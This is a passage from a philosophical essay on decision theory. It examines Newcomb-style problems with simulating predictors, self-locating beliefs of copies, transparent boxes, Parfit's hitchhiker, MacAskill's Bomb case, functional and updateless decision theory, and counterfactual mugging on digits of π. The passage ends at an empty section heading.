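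Neal avoids the assumption by having you update on everything you remember, including the fact that somebody has exactly those memories. Beauty's two wakings will differ in small details, so two wakings give about twice the chance that somebody has her precise memories, and she arrives at 1/3 for heads. But if the copy is flawless, this rule seems to favour the halfer's answer of 1/2. A copy that remembers and hears exactly what the real chooser does adds no second chance for those memories to occur, so their existence is no evidence for tails. The rule gives 1/3 only if the copy is at least slightly imperfect.

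### Why a nearly perfect predictor would simulate thoughts

Cooper and colleagues take the predictor's accuracy as given, while Neal asks what could produce it. Adding more attributes improves his category-based predictor only up to a point. Once the attributes include the strengths of individual connections between your neurons, nobody in the data is similar enough to you for the comparison to help. Neal argues that the predictor then has to use these details as your brain does, by working out which thoughts they lead to. It also has to simulate the room where you deliberate, which must be cut off from the outside world, and it has to finish the simulation before you start deliberating. If its computer is too slow, Neal suggests, the predictor could slow down time for you by putting you in a strong gravitational field.

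Nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original, so a perfect simulation of a person is impossible even in principle. A very good one might be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a predictor could create a conscious being quite like you, though for some people the copy would often choose differently from the original.

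If a predictor can be nearly perfect only by simulating you, and the simulation is conscious, you have to doubt that you are the original, and CDT recommends taking one box. Neal says in a footnote that he would treat an unconscious simulation like the category-based predictor, against which he takes both boxes, but he doesn't argue for this. His claim that CDT favours one box against a nearly perfect predictor therefore depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, as well as on the assumption that statistical methods can't be that accurate.

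Doubt about being a copy may also break Neal's condition that participants know everything about the setup except the prediction. Neal says that if we enforce the condition strictly, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. If we relax it, he takes one box. Either way, a functionalist never faces a nearly perfect predictor against whom taking both boxes is right.

Neal sets aside another worry, which he admits "would in reality loom large". Someone who can simulate your thoughts could simulate the whole situation, with no real chooser and no money. An honest Omega can remove this worry by saying, "There is a real chooser, and I will really pay." This is true whether the hearer is the real chooser or a simulated copy, so hearing it doesn't tell you which one you are.

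### When the predictor takes a vote

Since its simulations would be imperfect, the predictor might add some random variation, run several and predict the majority choice. Neal works through the case of three copies. You could then be any of the three or the real person, so your credence in being real is 1/4.

Suppose each of the four independently takes one box with probability *p*. If you are a copy, your choice matters only when the other two copies split, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a follower of CDT, the gain from taking one box is

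3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000

If everyone is certain to take one box, then *p* is 1 and the first term vanishes. The other two copies already make a majority, so taking both boxes loses nothing if you are a copy and gains $1,000 if you are real. A follower of CDT therefore can't stick to always taking one box. The two terms balance when *p* is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This is also the best policy ex ante. The real chooser's occasional extra $1,000 is worth about 17 cents a game, and the risk that two copies take both boxes in the same game costs about 8 cents, so he averages $1,000,000.08.

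Neal thinks even eight cents refutes the idea that you and your copies are one person who must always choose alike. If you were one person, randomising separately would make no sense.

The first term of the formula also vanishes when *p* is 0. Someone who expects every copy to take both boxes can't change the majority by taking one box, and would lose $1,000 by doing so if he were real. So he takes both, his copies reason in the same way, and the real chooser leaves with $1,000. This can't happen with a single copy, because that copy's choice alone settles the forecast. With three copies, CDT permits both a policy worth $1 million and one worth $1,000. A follower of EDT can avoid the worse outcome, because taking one box is evidence that the copies do the same. An honest Omega that polls three copies therefore brings back some of the disagreement between CDT and EDT that the either-or wording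 removed.

Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a story about two bank robbers, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora. The police question them separately, and each can cooperate with her sister by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against her. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff:

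| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think alike, so Dorothea's choice is evidence about Theodora's. Cooper and colleagues describe the connection with a *dependence function* F, which gives Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion when Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*. The 75-per-cent predictor has a dependence function too, F(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, the chance that it fills the box. For the twins, in one version of the story,

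F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora's chance of cooperating is exactly F(*p*) if, on each occasion, she runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority does with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Since Theodora decides twice, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder gives a credence of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

A policy is *ratifiable*, in the sense that Cooper and colleagues use, if no act looks better by the lights of CDT when you assume that you follow the policy everywhere else. These are the policies that CDT permits. In the twins' case there are three of them:

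| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Ex ante value | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68, the worst possible | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19, the best possible | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

It seems perverse that CDT permits the worst policy, but a theorem that Cooper and colleagues prove explains why. With thirding, CDT permits a policy exactly when the slope of ex ante value at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of every available act. The best policy always meets this condition, because no shift improves on it. The worst policy also meets it when it is a minimum at which the slope is zero in every direction.

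We could also require a policy to be stable, so that someone who drifts slightly away from it has a reason to return. Neal points out that his 0.99983 is stable. The requirement would rule out 0.36, since a Dorothea who drifts a little higher wants to go higher still. It would not rule out defecting every time, which gives her about a tenth of a point less than the best policy. Cooper and colleagues claim only that CDT is compatible with the best policy.

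### Predictors that no number of copies can imitate

A dependence function that comes from polling copies must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the available acts that can be written without negative coefficients. This is because a predictor who polls *N* copies sees only *N* choices, and the probability of each pattern of choices is the product of the probabilities of the acts chosen.

Cooper and colleagues give a simple function that fails, F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*). Under this function, your partner certainly cooperates if you decide by tossing a fair coin, and certainly defects if you never randomise. Three copies of you that toss coins will all cooperate one time in eight, and then they look the same as copies that always cooperate. Running more copies makes this rarer but can't rule it out. A predictor who reads your probabilities directly from your source code would not have this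 problem.

In another version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora's chance of cooperating on each occasion is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea does best by always trying to cooperate, which is worth 2.9. No number of copies can reproduce a square root exactly, because it isn't a polynomial, but Theodora could approximate it by running *N* simulations on each occasion and substituting the fraction that cooperate for *p*. With enough simulations, CDT permits only the best policy.

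Cooper and colleagues prove that copies can approximate any continuous dependence function, and that the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the original. The other policies that CDT permits may not converge in this way. An approximation can stay very close to the true curve while rippling up and down, and each ripple has level points where CDT can permit a policy that isn't the best. With badly chosen ripples, nearly any policy can look acceptable.

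The approximation also gives Dorothea odd beliefs. If we treat Theodora as running a thousand copies on each occasion, Dorothea should be about 99.95 per cent sure that she is one of them, even though Theodora is an ordinary woman in another cell who isn't running any copies.

Cooper and colleagues offer a method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, that uses no imaginary copies. They choose a weight for each part of the world that depends on you, based on how strongly that part's behaviour responds to a small change in your policy. Your credence in being that part is proportional to its weight times the expected number of times it acts. A further function specifies how your choice of act would change what that part does.

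For the medicated Dorothea, they use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for each of Theodora's decisions. Her credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2), or 1/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora on one of the two occasions, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on both by 0.2, which is worth 3 × 0.2. Her gain from cooperating is

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

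so she cooperates, as the best policy requires. The method works whenever the dependence function is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere.

But other weights would work equally well. If she expects to cooperate, setting every weight to 1 also meets the conditions and makes her credence in being herself 1/3. The three-copy model is just as adjustable, because Theodora could run a fourth copy on each occasion and ignore it, which would change 1/7 to 1/9. These changes don't affect which policies CDT permits, but they make the credences hard to take seriously as beliefs. If Omega runs copies, you can be right or wrong about how many it runs, but if nobody runs any, the 1/7 is only a number used in the calculation.

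Cooper and colleagues require that your beliefs about who you are not depend on the payoffs, so you may not decide that you are probably a copy because the prize is large. This helps explain why their method fails when the dependence function jumps. Suppose Omega fills Box 2 only for people who take one box with a probability of exactly one half. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. CDT permits this only if both acts look equally good, so the benefit of taking one box in case you are a copy must exactly offset the $1,000 you lose in case you are real. If Box 1 holds $2,000 instead, tossing a coin is still best, but the beliefs that made the two acts look equally good before no longer do. When the dependence function is smooth, the best policy shifts with the prizes, so the acts still look equally good. Cooper and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that for one problem with a jump,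 no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT permit the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that you give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

They also assume that you and your copies randomise independently, and one of their examples shows why this matters. You may pay $1 for either of two boxes, or refuse. Omega runs a copy of you and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy refuses, Omega picks a box at random. If you and the copy can toss separate coins, choosing a box by coin toss wins half the time and earns 50 cents on average. If your coin always lands as the copy's does, as it would for two runs of a program that use the same stored list of random numbers, you always pick the same box as your copy. That box is empty, so you should refuse. A follower of CDT can't settle on refusing. If he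 expects to refuse, he concludes that his copy refused too, so each box has an even chance of holding $3 and he expects to gain 50 cents on average by paying $1 for one. He would still pick a box if he thought he might be the copy, because a copy that expects the real chooser to refuse has nothing to lose by picking one.

### What counts as a copy

A commenter under *Omega lies* had raised the problem of independence years earlier, along with a more basic one. A CDT agent that wonders whether it is a copy needs a "finding copies of me in the world" module, and he thinks it is unclear how to design one, even in principle. He asks why a simulation should count as a copy of you when a prediction doesn't. He also asks about an imprecise simulation, and one that Omega runs in encrypted form, so that nobody without the key could recognise you in it.

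Even exact duplicates are hard to count. Neal notes that copying a participant would be easy if the participant were an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer, and asks whether running the program on two machines would create two conscious beings or one. If it would create two, the same question arises for a single machine that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors. If that also creates two, Omega could raise your credence in being a copy from 1/2 to 2/3 by running its simulation on such a machine.

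The commenter's own remedy is updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT estimates how strongly each thing correlates logically with its own decision, rather than sorting things into copies and non-copies. The answers to two sums correlate in this way if both depend on the same intermediate step. A simulation, an encrypted simulation and a rough prediction would each count to the extent that they correlate with the decision. UDT also differs on what you control. As Cooper and colleagues observe, someone who might be a copy influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which he is, whereas on theories based on logical correlation he influences both at once.

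Another commenter objects that this is no improvement, since nobody knows how to build the part that estimates logical correlations either. The reply is that every agent needs that part anyway. Even a follower of CDT has to decide whether a hard mathematical problem is worth working on, which requires a way to be uncertain about facts that logic already settles. CDT would then need the copy-finder as well. This is a fair argument that CDT needs an extra part, but it doesn't show that anyone can build either one.

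Cooper and colleagues treat being a copy as a matter of degree, since a weight can take any value from zero upwards. They also suggest that whether something counts as a copy might depend only on its behaviour. If you believe that something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy, even if it is just a prediction in Omega's mind. On this view, doubt about who you are doesn't require the prediction to be conscious, so the objection that simulations feel nothing wouldn't rule it out.

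They illustrate this with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. If you can see that your shoes are red and you know that your twin's are blue, you have conclusive evidence about which twin you are. But if you set your credence in being your twin to zero, CDT gives you no reason to cooperate, although her decision depends on yours as much as before. To get the best policy from CDT, you have to keep some credence in being the twin with blue shoes while looking at your red ones, which is close to deceiving yourself for the sake of a good decision.

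The mathematics sets no limit on which predictors this doubt can apply to. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open how the dependence comes about, so a predictor that uses church membership lists can have the same dependence function as one that runs copies on half of its coin tosses. Neal takes both boxes when the predictor uses church lists, because nothing he does could change them. Under Generalised Generalised Thirding, he would give some credence to being the prediction itself and take one box. The same reasoning seems to apply to Susan the smoker, in the version where the lesion affects how people decide. She would abstain because she might, in the relevant sense, be her own lesion. A defender of EDT might welcome that result, but most causal decision theorists would take it as a reason to limit the doubt to cases where somebody actually runs a copy.

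Only an Omega that runs copies can honestly tell you that you may be one. If Omega predicts from church lists instead and you ask whether you are a copy, the true answer is that you are the real chooser and the box is already full or empty.

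## Transparent boxes: showing the copy false evidence

In the versions so far, Omega misleads the copy by what it says, but if both boxes are transparent, it can do so without speaking. You walk into a room and see $1,000 in Box 1 and $1,000,000 in Box 2. As before, you may take both boxes or only Box 2. Omega filled Box 2 because it expected you to take only that box.

In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a close variant of this problem, in which you look inside Box 2 before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent version to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006.

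CDT recommends taking both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. EDT also recommends this, because once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. An updateless agent takes only Box 2, so it differs from both theories, as it does in counterfactual mugging.

### Two rules for filling the box

Your choice may depend on what you see, so it matters exactly what the predictor is trying to predict. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a demon fills Box 2 if she expects you to take one box and leaves it empty if she expects you to take both. The table shows the result for each of the four possible policies.

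| On seeing Box 2 full | On seeing Box 2 empty | If the demon fills it | If she leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000, prediction right | $0, prediction wrong |
| One box | Both | $1,000,000, prediction right | $1,000, prediction right |
| Both | One box | $1,001,000, prediction wrong | $0, prediction wrong |
| Both | Both | $1,001,000, prediction wrong | $1,000, prediction right |

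The demon can't correctly predict a contrarian who takes both boxes if Box 2 is full and only Box 2 if it is empty, because he always does the opposite of what she predicted. He gives up $1,000 whenever Box 2 is empty, but as long as such people exist, the demon can't predict everyone reliably.

If someone takes only Box 2 when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either prediction the demon makes about her will be correct. The demon can therefore give her either $1,000,000 or $1,000 and keep a perfect record.

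Drescher's version avoids both difficulties. Omega fills Box 2 if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Every policy determines whether you would, even that of the contrarian, who finds Box 2 empty and leaves with nothing. The rule has the same form as in the mugging, where Omega pays according to what you would do on tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Someone who takes one box if Box 2 is full and both if it is empty can then expect

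0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

and someone who takes both boxes whatever he sees can expect

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT who hears about the game in advance has a reason not to look, just as she had a reason not to learn her group in Neal's version. If she can see the boxes, she expects $11,000. If she puts on a blindfold before Omega makes its forecast, she takes one box and expects $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

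### A full box that exists only in the simulation

Omega has to show your copy a full Box 2 to find out by simulation how you would react to one. It must do this before deciding whether to fill the real box, so the copy sees a million dollars that Omega hasn't put there.

If the copy leaves the $1,000 behind, Omega fills the real box, and the real chooser sees a full box, as the copy did. If the copy takes both boxes, Omega leaves the real box empty, so the full box the copy saw existed only in the simulation.

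Omega has made no statement, so it hasn't lied, but it has given the copy false evidence. It could correct this by hanging the same sign in both rooms: "If you are a copy, the money in front of you is only a picture." The sign is true whether the reader is the copy or the real chooser, and it gives a causal reasoner who cares about the real chooser a strong reason to take one box.

Suppose Omega is practically never wrong and you expect to take both boxes if Box 2 is full. Then the real chooser will find Box 2 empty, so if you are looking at a full one, you must be the copy. By taking one box, you would win the real chooser $999,000 more, so your plan to take both undermines itself. If you expect to take one box instead, both you and your copy see a full box, and you have a credence of 1/2 in being the copy. The gain from taking one box is

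1/2 × 999,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,000

so you stick to your plan. CDT permits only one box here, even though you can see the million.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure but doesn't require a copy. You are dying in a desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

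Once you are in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because you are already safe. If you follow either theory and know that you do, you can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves you in the desert. An updateless agent pays, so the driver takes it to the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to leaving the $1,000 beside a full Box 2. In both cases, you get the large benefit only if somebody expects you to give up $1,000 afterward. They suggest that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes because the hitchhiker's story draws attention to dying in the desert, while the story of the boxes emphasizes the money left behind. Another explanation they suggest is that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life.

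The driver doesn't deceive anyone. She questions you and reads your face while you know you are in the desert, so no version of you has to see a city that isn't there. The argument for paying after you have already received the benefit therefore doesn't depend on false evidence, even if Omega's method of forecasting does. But in the desert, unlike in front of the boxes, you can resolve to pay while the driver is still deciding, and if she notices, your resolve causes her to take you.

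### Choosing a policy before looking

An updateless agent that faces the transparent boxes decides as follows:

1. It lists what it might see, which is Box 2 full or Box 2 empty.
2. It lists the four policies in the table.
3. For each policy, it works out what Omega would predict and how much money would follow on average, using the probabilities from before it looked.
4. It selects the policy with the highest average.
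5. It looks at Box 2 and does what the policy says for what it sees.

An updateless agent uses what it sees only at the last step, to look up its response to a full box. It chose that response without assuming that the box is full. An agent that updates looks first, discards every possibility in which the box is empty, and then compares the two acts. A commenter under *Omega lies* even claims that seeing what is in the box doesn't make its contents already determined, because an updateless agent still considers the possible worlds that its observation rules out.

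Yudkowsky and Soares get the same answer from *functional decision theory* (FDT). They treat your way of deciding as a mathematical function that turns what you see into a choice. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world are used to add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. Both results depend on the same sum, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Your choice and an accurate forecast of it depend on your decision function in the same way. Under FDT, you should give the output that would be best if the function gave it everywhere, including in the predictor's model of you.

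The difference from CDT is easier to see in symbols. Let *V* be the value of the outcome, *x* what you see, *a* an act and *f* your decision function. The operator "do" sets a variable from outside and changes only what depends on that variable.

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(act = *a*), you saw *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(*f*(*x*) = *a*))

In the CDT formula, what you saw is a fact about the world that you hold fixed while comparing acts, whereas in the FDT formula it only determines which output of *f* you are choosing.

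Suppose a follower of FDT sees that Box 2 is full. She first imagines that *f*(full) is "one box". In that case Omega probably predicted this and filled Box 2, so she expects the $990,010 calculated above. She then imagines that *f*(full) is "both". In that case Omega probably left Box 2 empty, so she expects $11,000. She therefore takes one box. Her estimate for taking both gives most weight to a case where Box 2 is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

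Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, though they say this makes no difference to the problems they discuss. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to imagine a function giving an output that it doesn't give, which raises a separate problem about false mathematics. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but the theory has few academic supporters. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, jokes that it has at most one. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a decision theorist replies by asking to be counted as a supporter, and sketches a version of FDT meant to avoid the main objections.

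One of those objections concerns what counts as computing your function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the two calculators run different algorithms, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same. He thinks no further fact settles whether they are the same, so no fact settles whether a predictor's model runs your algorithm. The objection is less troubling when the predictor copies your brain in detail than when it uses a rough model, but defenders of FDT need to answer it in both cases.

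### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection is a case he calls *Bomb*. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box, you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would choose, Left or Right. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

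CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if your function's output were Left, the simulation would have chosen Left too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100.

The figures do favour Left ex ante, if the predictor forecasts how you would react to a bomb. Someone who would take Left even on seeing the bomb burns to death once in 10²⁴ times and otherwise pays nothing. Someone who would take Right pays $100 almost every time. Let D be the value you put on your life in dollars. The policy of taking Left is better if

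D / 10²⁴ < 100

which means that D is less than 10²⁶ dollars. Anyone who would drive across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of death than one in 10²⁴.

### What the simulation saw

A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the story doesn't say what the simulated copy saw, which affects what an updateless agent should do. The table covers the two possibilities the commenter considers and adds a third, in which the copy can't see what is in the boxes.

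| What the copy sees | What the predictor learns | What an updateless agent does on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb in Left | Whether you take Left when it is safe | Takes Right |
| A bomb in Left, and the note | Whether you take Left despite the bomb | Takes Left |
| Closed boxes and no note | Which box you take when you know nothing | Takes Right |

If the copy sees no bomb, it takes Left, as almost anybody would, and the predictor puts no bomb there. A real chooser who finds a bomb can infer that the predictor made one of her very rare mistakes. His response to the bomb did not affect the forecast, so he should pay the $100 to take Right. The same is true if the copy chose between closed boxes. An updateless agent takes Left when it knows of no bomb and Right when it sees one, and this is not absurd.

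FDT recommends burning only in the middle row, where the predictor shows the copy a bomb and a note. The note says that the predictor has predicted Right and put a bomb in Left, but when the copy reads it, she has made no prediction yet and there is no real bomb. If the copy takes Right, she puts a real bomb in Left and leaves the same note for the real chooser, for whom it is true. If the copy takes Left, she has no reason to leave the real chooser such a note, so only the copy ever reads it. MacAskill's case therefore counts against FDT only if the predictor deceived the simulation. He doesn't mention this, and his objection doesn't require the simulation to be honest.

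Suppose the chooser knows that copies see a bomb too, and cares about the real chooser's interests even if he is a copy. If he follows CDT, he can then justify taking either box, whereas with the transparent boxes the same reasoning justified only one choice. If he expects to take Left, the real chooser will almost never see a bomb, so he is almost certainly a copy and can save the real chooser $100 by taking Left. If he expects to take Right, both the copy and the real chooser see a bomb. He then has an even chance of being the real chooser, who would burn if he took Left, so he takes Right.

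The commenter points out that someone who cares only about himself would take Right, because Left would kill him if he is real and his choice makes no difference to him if he is a copy. Updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader objects that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening his eyes. The commenter imagines the selfish person answering that he made no such commitment, and admits to being unsure how to reply.

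### Whether taking the bomb is absurd

MacAskill's objection relies on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, according to which, if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Someone who sees the bomb and takes Left knows that he is about to burn to death to save $100. MacAskill considers the recommendation to take Left much more implausible than the worst recommendations of EDT or CDT. He expects some readers to object that nobody should be completely certain about the world, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

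One defender of FDT replies in the comments that taking Left isn't bizarre, because in the story people who would take Left almost never meet the bomb. He compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then says the bet no longer looks so rational.

The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because a gambler who complains has usually already paid. Someone looking at the bomb has lost the bet but still has his stake, and the predictor is dead and can't collect it. He is more like a gambler deciding whether to honour a debt that nobody can enforce, and whether he should is what the two sides disagree about.

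The defender also argues that you shouldn't pose a decision problem without clearly explaining how people come to be in it. He calls this explanation the *construction* and wants to judge agents by how they do across every situation it might lead to. Under the construction of Bomb, almost everyone who would take Left gets a box with no bomb in it. If MacAskill had described only a choice between burning and paying $100, with no predictor, the problem would be radically different under FDT but the same under CDT and EDT.

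This amounts to judging a choice by its ex ante expected value, and MacAskill doubts that this is the right standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that if you went by your earlier probabilities, you should still choose avocado. The defender answers that even by those probabilities, the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always choose avocado".

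The defender is right about the sandwiches. An updateless agent can respond to what it learns, and in ordinary life it acts as an updating agent would. The two differ only when somebody acts on a forecast of how they would respond. This makes the theory much less eccentric than MacAskill's example suggests, but it doesn't make the theory's verdict in the bomb case any easier to accept.

### Whether the copy has to believe what it sees

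*Omega lies* claims that the arguments about Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging work only because the copy believes false statements. To test this, we can change what the copy believes while keeping what it sees the same. The table does this for someone who sees a full Box 2, when the predictor is accurate, runs copies, and pays the copies nothing.

| Chooser | Believes the full box is real | Thinks he may be the copy |
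|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, cares about the real chooser | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT, cares only about himself | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT, cares only about himself | Both boxes | One box |
| Updateless | One box | One box |

A selfish follower of EDT takes one box in the last column because taking both would be strong evidence that he is the copy, who gets nothing. If he takes one, he has an even chance of being the real chooser and winning the million.

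Counterfactual mugging follows the same pattern, with refusing in place of taking both boxes and paying in place of taking one. The exception is that a selfish follower of EDT refuses in either case, because paying is no evidence that he is real. An agent that updates and cares about the real chooser refuses only if it is sure that the coin landed tails. If the coin landed heads, a copy that is sure of this is wrong. *Omega lies* is right about such agents, but the false belief is needed for the argument for refusing, not the argument for paying.

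An updateless agent has to believe the rules of the mugging, but these are true for the copy too. The statement "It came up tails" is false for the copy, but the agent uses it only to tell which part of its policy applies. Omega could warn every hearer that the next thing it says may be false, and an updateless agent would still pay.

So the claim in *Omega lies* fails for agents that choose policies. Omega still has to show the copy the word "tails" or a picture of a full box, but this doesn't have to fool the copy.

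Schwarz sees this indifference to the evidence as a defect. You can see that there is a million dollars in the box, he says, yet FDT treats this as irrelevant. He raises the same complaint about blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who has written a computer virus that will cost both him and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay. An updateless program would refuse, so he never releases the virus. If he predicts this by running a copy of the program, only the copy ever faces the threat. Schwarz considers someone who is already being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by paying $1. He says that this person should of course pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

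Yudkowsky and Soares answer that followers of FDT end up richer. Schwarz replies, as he does to Ahmed, that this depends on whom you compare. Among people who see a full Box 2, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more, as they do among people who see an empty one. Followers of FDT do better overall because they see full boxes more often. He agrees that this would matter to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but even the engineer would have to consider whether somebody might punish agents for following FDT.

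He also describes a case in which you observe your own existence. You know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT doesn't have them and has a much better life. The case is awkward for FDT because you can hardly doubt that you exist, and having children now can't make your existence any more certain.

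MacAskill separates the question of what to do from the question of what kind of person to be, and thinks CDT can answer both. In his view, it may be best to be someone who pays the driver, even though paying her once you reach the city is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to taking one box, it should also be rational to act as if you had. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises.

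*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes keeping the updateless recommendations but explaining them as something like cooperating with your past self. On this view, you can admit that the box is full, or that the coin landed tails, and still give up the money because your earlier self would have wanted you to. This is an attractive explanation of why the hitchhiker should pay, since he made a promise in the desert. It is harder to apply to the mugging, where you learn about the game and the result at the same moment, so your earlier self never had a chance to agree to pay.

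## Counterfactual mugging with no false statement

In the ordinary mugging, the copy has to trust Omega about how the coin landed. If Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, the copy can check Omega's claim. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, describes a game of this kind. Omega says it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit.

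If you did not know the digit before Omega told you, you would have given each outcome a 50% chance, so a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. But unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit could only have been 8. The follow-up post dismisses this difference as a false intuition and treats the two games as essentially the same.

### How Omega asks about a false digit

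Omega needs a forecast only when the digit is odd. Suppose it uses the 10,001st digit of π, which is 5. Omega then has to find out what you would do if that digit were even, although it could not be. In the follow-up post, the chooser is a program that contains a procedure for calculating digits of π. Omega replaces that procedure with the answer "even" and runs the altered program. This is spoofing without any announcement, because the copy's own calculation gives it the false answer.

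Omega could tell the copy that the digit is even without changing the program. One commenter points out that "what you would do if you were told that it is even" has a definite answer, which Omega can find by running your program on that input. But a copy that checks the digit will get 5 and learn that Omega lied. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later LessWrong post about the same game, concludes that the game is well defined only if you don't check, "because Omega can just lie to you". If you do check, Omega is asking what you would do after verifying that an odd digit is even, and there may be no answer.

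The follow-up post also suggests treating the digit's position as the random draw. If Omega drew 10,001, it would ask the copy about digit 10,000, which is even, and the copy could check that digit as carefully as it liked. But Omega would falsely tell the copy that it had drawn 10,000, so the false statement would again be about something like a coin toss rather than about mathematics.

Altering a calculation is feasible if it sits in one place in the program. Another commenter asks whether you would also pay if the fact were that the 10,000th positive integer is even, or that 0 is even. To model you in a world where 0 is odd, Omega would have to change almost everything you know about numbers. You might pay under some of the many ways to do this and refuse under others, so the commenter concludes that Omega's result would depend on its programming. The reply is that these facts differ from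 a remote digit of π in degree. Little else that you know depends on the digit, so Omega can change it without changing much else.

Ordinary logic doesn't help Omega choose between alterations, because a false statement implies everything. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that takes a $5 bill over a $10 bill because it finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing. The statement about the $10 is then true because the program never takes it. In the same way, if the digit is odd, "if it is even, you pay" and "if it is even, you refuse" are both true. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposes that Omega believe whichever has the shorter proof. A reader objects that the digit's oddness might have a very short proof, and the agent would lose out through no fault of its own. The reply is that perhaps a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it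 is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory requires reasoning about impossible outputs, a difficulty they call "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* expresses less confidence. It asks which laws of logic would fail if a contradiction were true, and says the question may be meaningless.

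The example of the mathematicians is reassuring only because nobody has settled the conjecture. Someone who had proved it would have much more trouble saying what the world would be like if it were false. A copy that has worked out the digit has the same trouble.

### A copy that can work out the digit

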